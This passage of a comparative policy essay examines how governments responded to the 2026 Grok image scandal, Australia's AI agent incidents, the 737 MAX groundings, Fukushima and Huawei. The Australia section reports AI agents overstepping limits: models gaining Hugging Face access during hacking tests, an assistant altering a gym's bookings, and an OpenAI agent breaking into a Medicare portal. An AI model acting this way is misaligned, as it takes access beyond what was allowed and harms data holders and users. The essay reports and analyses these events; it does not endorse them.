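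None of this moved the European Commission towards a ban, and Farrant notes that it had not signalled it was considering one. Anger on this scale may explain why so many governments commented within a week. Showing that anger also explains which countries imposed blocks would have required polls that asked Indonesians and Malaysians the same question in the same weeks and found them angrier than the British.

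### Prominent victims and the politicians who spoke up

The highest-ranking victim the press identified was Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. On 4 January a user posted a photograph of her addressing parliament, with a caption saying she was proposing to ban the burqa. Prospect's *The misogynist world of Grok* (2026) reports that others replied by telling Grok to put her in a bikini, then to put her in a Confederate flag bikini, then to have her bend down. Sweden's prime minister called such images unacceptable on 8 January, according to The Star's *EU orders X to keep Grok documents for longer* (2026).

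A Reuters round-up of government responses lists condemnation as Sweden's only reaction. Swedish leaders spoke out because a member of the cabinet was a victim, but the power to supervise X lay mainly in Brussels, where the Commission ordered the company that same day to keep its Grok files. The timing may be a coincidence, since the order extended one from 2025.

Almost every official statement mentions children, including those of governments that did little, so concern for children can't explain why some countries acted faster. It may explain why hardly any politician defended the images. The legal treatment did differ. The Philippines classed Grok's "undressing" function as a cybercrime in the category of online child sexual abuse, Trajano writes, while Australia's regulator found that the images it had reviewed fell short of the legal threshold.

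Politicians' demands had the clearest effect when they went to a body that could open a case in response to a complaint. Hendrix and Jahangir report that Paris prosecutors took up the matter at once after French lawmakers complained. In Brazil, Erika Hilton reported Grok and X to federal prosecutors and the data protection authority. The prosecutors were later among the bodies that issued the 30-day warning.

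The effect of political pressure is harder to see in Britain. Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised Ofcom "our full support to take action" on 8 January, but Ofcom had already given X until 9 January to explain itself. The pressure did not start the process, though it may have led Ofcom to open its investigation sooner, only a weekend after that deadline.

American politicians split partly along party lines. The three senators who wrote to Apple and Google were Democrats, as is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and Musk had campaigned against their party in 2024. Ted Cruz, who had welcomed X's promises, is a Republican. But the 35 state attorneys general who signed the letter to xAI must have come from both parties, since neither party has that many.

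### Religious morality or digital safety?

Moral disapproval of pornography may help explain why Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, all religious societies, blocked Grok. Ang (2026) points out in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* that both countries have strict rules on online pornography. Indonesia has used its 2008 pornography law to charge creators, including foreigners, on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. According to Reuters, Indonesia also cited its anti-pornography laws when it blocked Grok.

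Trajano disagrees. *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*, first published by the Lowy Institute, argues that the blocks applied established policy on digital safety, rights and the duties of platforms. Officials in all three countries described the blocks in those terms and made lifting them conditional on better safeguards. Chew Han Ei, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, similarly told Ang that governments were losing patience with companies that release a product first and fix it later.

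Officials' statements are weak evidence of why they acted. A minister who wants concessions from an American company and approval abroad has good reason to talk about safety rather than religious morality. Officials' demands are better evidence of their motives, but that evidence is mixed.

Moral norms shaped what governments demanded over Grok. Malaysia's regulator objected to images that were "obscene, sexually explicit, indecent, grossly offensive, and non-consensual", and only the last of those terms concerns the person in the picture. Indonesia obtained a promise that Grok would not produce pornography, and the Philippines wanted the same. A regulator concerned only with victims would not have objected to a sexual picture of an invented adult. But pornography as such was probably not the main objection, because all three governments left X accessible even though it has formally allowed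 consensual pornography since 2024.

Concern for digital safety doesn't fully explain the responses either. Malaysia and Australia both decided in 2025 to keep children under 16 off social media, which suggests they are similarly willing to restrict platforms for safety, but only Malaysia blocked Grok. South Korea made it a crime in 2024 even to watch deepfake pornography, but it also did not block Grok.

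The two explanations probably apply at different stages. Disapproval of pornography helped produce laws such as Indonesia's in 2008, which then made it easy to act against a chatbot for reasons a secular regulator would share. A chatbot that did serious, visible, non-sexual harm in the same three countries would be a better test. If those countries blocked it just as fast, their habit of blocking would matter more than religion.

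### Ireland and X's European base

X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland has more to lose from a dispute with the company than most EU countries. On 8 January Ireland's media minister, Patrick O'Donovan, said "it's people using the app that's making the images", according to The Journal's *Media Minister criticised for arguing X is not responsible*. Sinéad Gibney, an opposition member of parliament, accused the government of "cosying up to" big technology companies because they "bring in tax and jobs".

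There is little evidence for the accusation, though it is plausible. O'Donovan also said that Grok, the regulator and the state had responsibilities, and the next day he announced that he had deleted his X account, The Journal later reported. Officials with no stake in X's Irish headquarters also focused on users. The US Justice Department talked about prosecuting individuals, and Malaysia's regulator began by announcing investigations of users.

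The Irish government was also divided. On the day of O'Donovan's remark, the junior minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, told Irish radio that the images of children broke Irish and EU law, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CnaM 'engaging with EU' on Grok concerns* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *Minister claims users, not X, responsible for generating explicit images with Grok* called his remark a break with his colleagues' consensus. If the cabinet had agreed to shield X, its ministers would probably have been more consistent in public.

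Smyth met X's executives on 16 January and welcomed the changes to Grok, but said concerns remained about the separate Grok app. The prime minister, Micheál Martin, said the government would keep its own use of X under review and ruled out a "knee-jerk reaction", according to RTÉ's *'Concerns remain' over Grok as minister meets X officials*. That day X declined to appear before a parliamentary committee, although Meta and TikTok had agreed to.

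Divided responsibilities made it easy for each minister to say that someone else was in charge. A statement from Smyth's Department of Enterprise (2026) assigned privacy to the Data Protection Commission and the Digital Services Act to the European Commission, working with Ireland's media regulator. The justice minister was responsible for the law against sharing intimate images. *Media Minister dismisses calls for X to be banned in Ireland* (Holmes) reports that when the Labour Party called for a ban on X, O'Donovan replied that the Commission was the regulator. His answer was legally correct and also convenient for him.

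This makes the Grok case a poor test of whether economic dependence softened Ireland's response, because Ireland had little power over X that it could have held back. Privacy is the exception, since the Irish privacy authority leads on X for the whole EU. It opened its inquiry on 16 February, about two weeks after its British counterpart and a month after Canada's, which had an existing case to extend. That delay doesn't suggest that it was protecting X, especially as it had taken X to court in 2024.

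### The cost of losing one chatbot

Blocking Grok caused a country little disruption. People could switch to ChatGPT or another rival, and they could still reach friends and customers and follow the news on X. Grok's separate app was at the top of Apple's Irish download chart on the day O'Donovan spoke, but a chatbot is much easier to replace than a social network.

Officials were more careful about restricting X itself than about restricting its chatbot, Grok. Canada ruled out banning X, and Irish ministers kept posting there while criticising it. Grok is easier to replace than X, which helps to explain why all three governments that blocked a service chose the chatbot. It doesn't explain why Britain blocked nothing, since Grok was as easy to replace there as in Indonesia.

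Hopes of AI investment did not prevent the blocks either. Indonesians were among the most optimistic people in the Ipsos survey about AI's effect on their jobs and the job market, so their government had reason to want the industry to grow. But a temporary block on one product, with stated conditions for lifting it, probably worries other investors very little. Writing new rules for the whole industry is a harder choice, which Australia faced later in 2026.

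### A breach in Australia's health system

In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a national AI plan that included faster approval of data centres to attract global investment, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*. Between July and September his government faced three incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Some of OpenAI's models gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, responded on 24 July with a public notice about the opportunities and risks of such systems. In August a news report described an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead and had removed another customer from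 a waiting list. The agency issued a second notice the next day (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

In September, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* dates the breach to 18 June and says the agent was researching public spending on medicines. The agent reached "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. Prime Minister Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government planned a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

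| Incident in 2026 | Who was affected | Australian response |
|---|---|---|
| Grok images, January | Private individuals, Australians among them | Regulator assesses reports; no formal action known |
| Hugging Face, July | A company abroad | Public notice with advice |
| Gym bookings, August | Customers of an Australian gym | Public notice with advice |
| Medicare portal, disclosed in September | The Australian government | Plans for new laws, a regulator and penalties |

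Local harm alone doesn't explain how strongly Australia responded. Australians were among the people who complained about Grok images, and the gym was in Australia, yet the response to both incidents was mild. Australia responded strongly when an AI agent got into the state's own health system, even though the prime minister thought it had done little damage. A focusing event doesn't have to be very harmful to get a problem onto the agenda, and ministers can hardly leave a breach of their own system to someone else.

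Other factors may also have shaped Australia's response. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI took about three months to tell the government, and that ministers considered including a duty to report breaches in laws starting in 2027. The delay may have angered them as much as the breach. The title of Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) indicates that Albanese was already pressing for stronger safeguards. The article also notes that the breach exposed gaps in Australia's own defences, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra. Those gaps and delays give the government a reason to keep attention on OpenAI.

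Governments whose own systems were untouched could also read OpenAI's public disclosures. Australia's notice on Hugging Face, for example, gave advice to Australian organisations. A fair comparison would look at how other countries responded to the Medicare breach. If they also began planning regulators, the disclosure itself would be the more likely cause. If they only issued advice, Australia's stronger response to the Medicare breach would owe more to being the victim.

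OpenAI had more reason to cooperate in Canberra than X had in Dublin, because the Australian government was planning rules that would apply to OpenAI for years, while the Irish committee could do little to X. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new safety measures.

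Australia promised tougher rules despite hoping for investment, and The Straits Times reports that even data centre approvals came under closer scrutiny. But the new measures were not due before 2027, and none penalised OpenAI for what its agent did in June. Promising rules was easier than it will be to decide how large the penalties should be and which data centres to refuse, when the conflict with investors will be sharper.

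## Do governments copy one another?

Officials in different countries read the same news and know what other governments have done, so one country's response to an AI incident can change another's. A government may learn from the other country's response, use it as political cover for its own, or feel less pressure to act because another country already has. Explanations based on a country's laws, politics or alliances leave out this influence.

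Learning means using what another government has found out. The first government to act has usually gathered evidence or worked out a legal argument that others can reuse. France's privacy authority asked Italy's about the basis for its ChatGPT order, and the European task force on ChatGPT later gave regulators a regular way to exchange information. Learning can also slow other governments down, for instance if they see users easily getting round a block.

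Cover means that acting becomes politically safer once others have acted. A minister who blocks a popular product alone risks ridicule at home and anger from the company's home state. Ministers who do it later can point to those who went first, even if the first ones were wrong about the product.

If a company changes its product everywhere to satisfy one government, other governments have less reason to copy that government's action. After the Italian order, OpenAI gave people across Europe a form to object to the use of their data, so German regulators got part of what they might have demanded without ordering anything. This can make governments look more different than they are, because two may be equally willing to ban a product but only the faster one does.

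### More than eighty groundings in eight days

Aviation has a much larger example than any AI incident, and every decision in it is dated. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

According to CAPA's *Aviation safety regulators may diverge over Boeing 737 MAX's return*, regulators usually coordinate when they ground an aircraft model (forbid it to fly), and the regulator in the manufacturer's home country usually leads. For Boeing, that is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On 11 March the FAA confirmed that the 737 MAX was fit to fly, but China had already grounded it that day.

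| Date in March 2019 | Authorities that grounded the plane | Running total | Among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 2 | China, Indonesia |
| 12 | 25 | 27 | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU's aviation safety agency |
| 13 | 37 | 64 | Canada, Brazil, the United States |
| 14 to 18 | About 20 | More than 80 | Japan, Russia, Mexico, Argentina |

At least 27 authorities acted before the FAA did, and about 20 acted on later days. The table counts the EU's agency as well as 15 member states that issued their own orders, including Britain, which was still a member. Counting the EU only once leaves just under 70 authorities but doesn't change the overall pattern. Two acted on the first day, 13 on the second, 34 on the third and about 20 over the next five.

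The number of new bans each day rose for two days and then fell. If authorities had decided independently, with the same chance of acting each day, the first day would probably have been the busiest, because the most authorities were still undecided then. A cascade can produce this rise and fall, because each ban makes the next more likely until few authorities are left. But the same pattern can appear without copying if regulators need a day or two to gather evidence and draft an order.

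### Did the others follow China?

Several accounts say that governments copied one another when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety* (2019) reports that China's ban triggered a cascade of others, and quotes the Chinese official Li Jian as saying that the FAA had difficulty deciding, "so we took the lead". The ban was expensive for China's own airlines. South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8* reports that it stopped 96 planes, about a quarter of all the MAX 8s in operation, after months in which Chinese officials felt that Boeing and the Americans had not answered their safety questions. A regulator that accepts such a cost probably believes its own warning. New Zealand's ban gave other countries much less information, because only Fiji Airways flew the plane there.

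Because China was a rival of the United States, other governments could have dismissed its ban as politics. This became harder once Britain and Australia, both close American allies, had grounded the plane too. In *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World*, Palazzo and Whitley (2019) viewed the later bans by New Zealand, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates as helping to legitimise China's decision. Governments that follow can therefore give political cover to the one that acted first, as well as receiving it.

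Many authorities also had their own reasons. Indonesia grounded the plane nine hours after China, but the Lion Air crash had been an Indonesian disaster. The EU's agency cited similarities with the Lion Air data and how unusual it was for a new model to have two fatal accidents in under six months. Almond (2019), in *REBUILDING U.S. AVIATION LEADERSHIP*, attributes the foreign groundings to what governments perceived as a tepid and ambiguous response from Boeing and the FAA. If so, many regulators were reacting to the same American failure, and China simply reacted first.

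Bans can also spread for practical reasons. The Canadian airline Sunwing stopped flying its four MAX jets before Canada banned them, saying that some of its destinations had closed their airspace to the plane. One country's ban on a chatbot is very unlikely to disrupt its use in another country in this way.

The FAA at first refused to treat other regulators' decisions as evidence. Palazzo and Whitley report that the FAA said no other authority had given it data that would justify a grounding. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, it reversed itself on 13 March, citing new information from the wreckage about similarities between the crashes. Canada's transport minister, who had called a ban premature the day before, also cited new information that day.

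The FAA's explanation is plausible, but senators from both parties were also pressing for the plane to be grounded, and Elizabeth Warren urged the agency to "follow the lead" of other countries. President Trump announced the American grounding himself. The new evidence and the political pressure reached the agency within the same two days, so we can't tell from the dates alone which changed its mind.

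Regulators were slower to follow one another in lifting the 737 MAX bans than in imposing them. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, but regulators elsewhere held off, according to *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX* (Freed and Lampert, 2020).

### How many opinions are behind the bans?

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who learn from one another's choices can end up making decisions that reflect only what the first few knew. Suppose a plane is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each regulator has a private test result that is right two times out of three. The regulators decide in turn, seeing earlier decisions but not earlier test results. A regulator who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

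The first regulator follows its own test result. If the first two both ban the plane, the odds that it is dangerous are 5 to 2. A third regulator whose own test points to a safe plane halves those odds to 5 to 4. The plane is still more likely to be dangerous than safe, so the third regulator bans it too. Every later regulator faces the same calculation, so eighty bans in a row would rest on the test results of two regulators. Even if the plane were safe, the first two would both ban it 22 per cent of the time.

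The real groundings had a stronger basis than this, because regulators could talk to one another and crash investigators kept finding new facts. Investigators later traced both crashes to the same flight-control software. The example shows only that the number of countries banning a product is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence against it.

### The three blocks in Southeast Asia

By contrast, only Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, all between 10 and 16 January 2026. One reason may be that X restricted Grok for all users on 14 January, four days after the first block, while Boeing had no quick fix for its plane. Aviation regulators could also ground a plane on their own authority, but many governments could not block a chatbot that way.

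The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Philippines Joins Regional Action to Address Concerns Over Generative AI Tools* (2026) describes the Philippine action as mirroring those of the other two countries and as part of a regional pattern. That pattern could have come from similar laws, similar harm or copying, and the three countries' records differ.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
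| Own evidence of harm | Preliminary inquiry into photos of Indonesians | Findings of repeated misuse and two replies from X | No recorded local case |
| Steps before any other country's block | Threat on 7 January | Notices on 3 and 8 January | None known |
| References to other countries' actions | No earlier block to cite | By the minister, two days after the block | By officials, when they ordered the block |

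Indonesia can't have copied another country's block, because no country had imposed one yet. Malaysia, India and France may still have encouraged it, since they had already begun to act when its ministry made its threat, as Arab News noted at the time. If Malaysia's notice of 3 January counts as the start, Indonesia followed Malaysia.

Malaysia's block looks like the next step in a process already under way. The regulator's reasons, as reported in Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026), concern its own notices and X's inadequate replies, with no mention of Indonesia. Ng and Tarigan report that both regulators concluded that existing controls were failing, but each had looked into the matter itself.

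The best hint that Indonesia influenced Malaysia is the timing. The Malaysian regulator received X's second reply on Friday and ordered its block on Sunday, the day after Indonesia's, rather than waiting for the working week. Indonesia's example may have brought the block forward by a few days, though the regulator may simply have thought the matter urgent.

Two days later, Malaysia's communications minister told reporters that the country was not alone, citing Indonesia's block and Britain's inquiry, according to Bernama's *OBSCENE CONTENT* (2026). This is a clear case of using other governments' actions as political cover. It shows how the minister defended the decision, but not why the regulator recommended it.

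The evidence of copying is much stronger for the Philippines. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) reports that the ministry ordered the block as a precaution, without any recorded local case. Renato Paraiso, head of the cybercrime centre, said Grok might not yet be popular in the country but officials had seen what it could do elsewhere. Henry Aguda, the minister in charge, likewise said that "other countries have shown the kinds of harm Grok AI can cause", as quoted in Daily Tribune's *Grok seeks reprieve after Phl ban* (2026). Both statements describe learning, but Aguda also sought cover, adding that "it's not just us" because other agencies were watching the harm too.

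A report by the Philippine state news agency, carried by SunStar, wrongly listed Britain, France, South Korea and the EU among the places that had banned Grok. Newsbytes.PH reported more accurately that these jurisdictions had "taken steps". A government that believed the list would have thought that far more places had banned Grok than actually had.

Copying alone doesn't explain the Philippine block. Aguda said President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had told officials to act before potential harm reached the public. The government also had a routine for blocking sites. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026) reports that Filipinos who tried to open Grok's website saw a type of error message familiar from earlier blocks on unregistered cryptocurrency exchanges. In June 2026 the cybercrime centre ordered a temporary block on the online game GoreBox after a school shooting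 in Tacloban killed three students, according to Newsbytes.PH's *CICC orders temporary block on GoreBox after Tacloban school shooting* (2026). That block followed a domestic event, which suggests that officials were ready to block online services with or without a foreign example.

Similar harm explains the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks better than the Philippine one, because Philippine officials had no local victims to point to. Experts told Ang that government action was probably inevitable once sexual deepfakes had become so easy to make. Similar legal powers help to explain all three blocks, but copying explains why the Philippines used its powers that week. Most likely, Indonesia and Malaysia acted mainly on their own findings, while the Philippines relied on those findings and already had the means to act.

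The governments did not act as a group, however. Trajano warned that the blocks could fragment the region's rules because the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had not coordinated them. Each government also lifted its block separately. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, as Wong reports, two days after the Philippines and while Indonesia's was still in force.

X's promise did not immediately satisfy the Philippines, where officials announced a block on Grok only hours later, according to Khaleej Times' *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026). By 19 January, the ministry accepted that xAI had dealt with the immediate misuse and prepared to let Grok return.

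### Evidence that would settle the question

Public references to other countries are the easiest evidence to collect, but officials choose them with an audience in mind. Ministers may mention other countries to deflect criticism of a decision they made alone, or leave out a neighbour they copied because they want to sound independent. References made before a decision are better evidence than those made afterwards, and a reference to a particular finding is better evidence of learning than a list of countries.

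Internal documents would be more reliable evidence. A Malaysian draft order from 9 January would show that the regulator had decided before Indonesia's block, while a message on 10 January asking for Indonesia's reasoning would suggest that the block influenced Malaysia's decision. Records of calls between regulators and passages in one country's order that repeat another's wording would also help. New Zealand's aviation regulator, for example, publicly acknowledged that it grounded the 737 MAX after discussions with other authorities, including the FAA.

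Researchers can also compare incidents. If the Philippines blocks products just as quickly when no neighbour has acted, its own laws and habits matter more than copying. The GoreBox order is one such case, but it followed a fatal shooting, which puts much more pressure on a government than a foreign scandal does.

### Counting countries that copy

Copying is a problem for any study that treats each country as a separate test of a theory. Four of the governments compared earlier could block a service without a court, and three of those four blocked Grok, a consistency of 0.75. Treating the Philippines as a copy and leaving it out lowers the consistency to two out of three, or 0.67. Leaving out Malaysia as well lowers it to 0.5, because only Indonesia, which blocked Grok, and India, which did not, remain.

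Statisticians use a formula from survey research to estimate how many independent cases a group of similar ones should count as. It divides the number of cases, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, where *r* measures how alike the decisions are beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for independent decisions to 1 for perfect copies. If *r* were 0.5, the three blocks would count as one and a half independent cases. Even if *r* were 0.1, the more than 80 aviation authorities would count as only about nine.

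A government can copy another country's block only if it has the legal power to impose one. Ofcom knew what Indonesia had done but would still have needed a judge to order a block. The first government to act affects when others follow, but the law may determine which of them can.

Countries that did nothing are not independent cases either. X changed Grok for all users while several governments were pressing the company, so some governments that had not yet acted, perhaps including Britain's, no longer needed to.

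## What have studies of many countries found?

About a dozen governments acted over the Grok images, too few to separate the effects of law, politics, alliances and copying. Researchers have larger samples for other shocks and technologies. The closest precedent is the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, which followed an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011. Every government that ran reactors or planned to build them learned of the accident at almost the same time, but they drew very different conclusions.

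### One accident and ninety countries

Researchers compared 90 countries to find out why only some changed their nuclear programmes after Fukushima. Germany, Belgium and Italy changed course, while China, Russia and Vietnam carried on. Countries with more open media and more stable politics were more likely to change course. Countries with stronger "voice and accountability", broadly the ability of citizens to choose and criticise their government, were less likely to change course.

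These results are hard to reconcile, because open media and accountable government usually go together. A regression estimates the effect of each predictor while holding the others constant. When two predictors are closely related, the estimates depend on the few countries where they differ, so the predictors can appear to have opposite effects by chance. A political explanation is also plausible. Open media can quickly turn a distant accident into domestic news, but an accountable government may need the consent of parliament, courts and industry before it can close anything. The statistics aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

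The sample also contains less information than its size suggests. Only about 30 countries had working reactors in 2011, so most of the 90 could change only a plan or a law. Few seem to have changed much. *NEA Report Examines Impact Of Fukushima On Global Energy Policies* (Dalton, 2017) reports that the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, found little lasting change outside Japan that it could attribute directly to the accident. The agency counted 33 reactor construction starts and 38 new grid connections. If only a handful of the 90 countries changed course, classifying two or three of them differently could alter the result.

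According to Dalton, countries already committed to nuclear power generally stayed committed, and those planning to give it up did so faster. The three countries that changed course fit this description. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Belgium had done the same in 2003. Italy had closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum and was planning to return to nuclear power when the accident happened. A dataset comparing 2010 with 2012 would record three changes of policy, while one starting in 2003 would record three countries returning to earlier decisions.

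After the Fukushima accident, governments differed less over safety than over energy policy. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* reports that countries worldwide checked the safety of all operating reactors and tightened their requirements, whether they were expanding nuclear power or abandoning it. Technical experts could agree on what had gone wrong without settling whether their own country should keep its reactors.

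Public opinion doesn't explain the policies well either. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* uses polls from 1996 to 2016 in more than 23 countries and finds that national characteristics explained little of the shift in opinion, apart from how much a country depended on nuclear electricity. Other research found that the accident affected opinion less in countries farther from Japan, and that support fell more where new reactors were under construction. Yet Germany, far from Japan, closed reactors within days, while nearby China kept expanding nuclear power.

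### Germany, Britain and Japan

Comparing a few countries closely gives a better idea of how these decisions came about. In *Climate policies after Fukushima*, Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka (2013) studied three governments that had all wanted a larger role for nuclear power before the accident.

| | Germany | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before the accident | Longer lives for existing reactors | New reactors | Nuclear share of electricity to rise from about 30% to at least 50% by 2030 |
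| Early response | Stops eight reactors for three months | Chief inspector reviews safety | Many reactors shut down |
| Decision on nuclear power | Summer 2011: close all reactors by the end of 2022 | Continue as planned | September 2012: aim for no nuclear power in the 2030s |

Germany had planned to close its nuclear reactors before the Fukushima accident. In 2000 the government and the power companies agreed to close each reactor after about 32 years of operation, and a 2002 law put this into effect. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition reversed the policy, extending the life of each of the 17 reactors by eight to 14 years. In a poll for the environment ministry, 63 per cent of Germans opposed the extension and 25 per cent supported it. The accident happened five months later. Merkel's government stopped eight reactors within about a week and then made the closures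 permanent.

State elections made the matter more urgent. Baden-Württemberg was due to vote on 27 March, 16 days after the accident. The state had four reactors, and Merkel's Christian Democrats had led it for almost six decades. Skea and colleagues write that party leaders feared losing votes and feared that their position on nuclear power would rule out a future coalition with the Greens.

Meyer and Schoen (2015) used several surveys and simulations to study how the reversal affected voters. They expected that it could keep the governing parties from losing votes but could not win them new ones. After the accident, those parties' supporters in particular became more sceptical of nuclear power, and they were especially ready to believe that the government had really changed its position. A government with such supporters has good reason to act before an election. The Christian Democrats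 still lost power in Baden-Württemberg, and the state got Germany's first Green premier.

The election helps explain the speed of the decision, but not why Germans wanted to give up nuclear power. Skea and colleagues think growing trust in renewable energy was probably the most important reason. In 1991, 60 per cent of Germans expected nuclear power to be a major energy source 30 years later, but by 2004 only 26 per cent did. The accident changed general attitudes to nuclear power only slightly, because many Germans had never liked it and had accepted it only as a necessity.

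British voters had no large anti-nuclear party. The Conservatives and Labour both supported new reactors, and the Liberal Democrats, who had opposed them at the 2010 election, accepted them after joining the government as junior partners. The chief inspector found no reason to restrict the existing plants, and a poll in summer 2011 found that 36 per cent supported new reactors and 28 per cent opposed them. The accident did affect Britain indirectly, because the German firms RWE and E.ON, which faced a nuclear phase-out at home, withdrew from a British reactor project in March 2012.

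*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 established democracies between March 2011 and March 2013, using news agency reports, polls, legislation, parliamentary records and newspaper editorials. The researchers suggest that events like Fukushima are more likely to change policy when intense protest matches wider public opinion and has the support of major political allies. They also suggest that protest is more likely where campaigners already have organisations and a continuing debate to build on. Germany had all of these and Britain lacked most of them. But the researchers drew these hypotheses from the 12 countries and offer them for later research, so the same countries can't also be used to test them.

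Japan, where the accident happened, took 18 months to announce a phase-out. By then it had already lost most of its nuclear electricity, because reactors that shut for inspection stayed off when local communities resisted their return. Only two reactors were running on 1 November 2012. The government held a national debate over three options for the future, but the cabinet never formally approved the whole resulting strategy. Japan's response therefore looks slower when measured by when the government chose a policy than by when the reactors stopped.

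The size of each country's reaction also depends on the measure. *Comparing electricity transitions*, by Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, lists what each country planned before and after the accident. Germany's 2010 plan included 84 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in 2030, and later projections included none. Japan's planned amount fell from 537 terawatt-hours to between 213 and 234. Germany cut its plans by 100 per cent and Japan by just under 60 per cent, but Japan's cut was more than three times as large in terawatt-hours.

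Cherp and colleagues trace the differences between Germany and Japan to the 1990s. Germany's demand for electricity stagnated, and it could generate 75 to 90 per cent of its electricity from domestic sources, including coal. Japan's demand kept growing and its domestic share was only 20 to 45 per cent, so nuclear power was harder to give up. Germany's Social Democrats, who passed the 2002 law with the Greens, also had long-standing ties to the coal industry, which benefited when nuclear power declined.

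### Why the explanations for Fukushima disagree

Skea and colleagues compare Germany, Japan and Britain in a table of ten indicators, which they call a subjective view. Only three indicators have the same value for Germany and Japan but a different one for Britain: sensitivity to nuclear accidents and weapons, possession of nuclear weapons, and plans for a phase-out. The phase-out plans can't explain Japan's decision, because Japan was planning to expand nuclear power until the accident and made its phase-out plan afterwards. In the table, Britain also has the least need of nuclear power for its energy security, yet its government was the only one of the three that stayed committed to building new reactors.

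In *Comparing Nuclear Power Trajectories in Germany And the UK*, Johnstone and Stirling (2015) asked which of the two countries a researcher would expect to abandon nuclear power. They used nine criteria, divided into 30 measures. Five of the criteria concerned the energy industry, including the strength of nuclear engineering and the supply of renewable energy. Together, these suggested that Britain was more likely to abandon nuclear power, the opposite of what happened. The other four criteria, which concerned military and political conditions, fitted the outcome better, especially Britain's military nuclear programme and the quality of democracy, which political scientists rate higher in Germany.

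With nine criteria and two countries, four or five criteria would be expected to fit by chance. Johnstone and Stirling acknowledge that they found a correlation, not a cause. Their result on democracy is also in some tension with the 90-country study, in which greater accountability was associated with less change. The two studies measure different things, and neither is a good basis for predicting how a more democratic government will react to an accident.

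### Which states rejected Huawei

Nuclear accidents provide little evidence about how a company's home state affects governments' decisions. The dispute over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, provides better evidence. The United States spent years urging other countries to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, warning that China could use the equipment for spying. Researchers used news reports to rate the policies of 70 of the world's larger economies as of 15 October 2021, on a four-point scale from full acceptance of Huawei to full rejection.

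They analysed the scale with ordered logit, a method for outcomes that have a natural order but no fixed distance between steps, such as a letter, an investigation and a block. It estimates how much each predictor changes a country's odds of being higher on the scale, and assumes that the effect is the same at every step.

The predictors came from three theories of how states behave. If governments respond to threats, their distance from China and their economic and military strength should matter. If they follow a protector, their alliances with the United States, the number of American troops they host and the share of their weapons they buy from America should matter. If trade gives a partner influence, imports and exports should matter.

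Dependence on American protection gave the clearest results. The table shows the predicted likelihood of the two extreme positions, with the model's other predictors held at their averages.

| Relationship with the United States | Full use of Huawei | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 41% | 2% |
| Alliance | 20% | 6% |
| Fewest American troops | 44% | 2% |
| Most American troops | 5% | 25% |
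| No American weapons imports | 31% | 4% |
| Largest share of American weapons | 8% | 18% |

The number of American troops in a country had the strongest effect on whether it fully banned Huawei. A formal alliance was a weaker predictor, significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser test than the usual 5 per cent. Even the country with the most American troops had only a one in four chance of a full ban. Japan had fully banned Huawei by then, but Germany and South Korea, which each host tens of thousands of American soldiers, had not.

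Trade mattered much less. Of six measures of trade with China and the United States, only the share of imports that came from China had a significant effect, and only at the 10 per cent level. Countries with a higher share were more willing to accept Huawei. But even if none of the six measures had a real effect, there would be a 47 per cent chance of at least one appearing significant at that level, assuming the measures were unrelated. Countries with larger economies or higher military spending were more likely to reject Huawei, while distance from Beijing made no difference.

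The study has three weaknesses that matter for AI. With only 70 countries, the researchers could put no more than four or five predictors in one model, so they could not compare all 13 at once. News reports are a rough guide to countries in the middle of the scale, although the researchers checked their coding against other studies and got similar results with six categories. The most important weakness is that the United States does not station troops at random. A government that fears China may both welcome American soldiers and reject Huawei, even without pressure from Washington.

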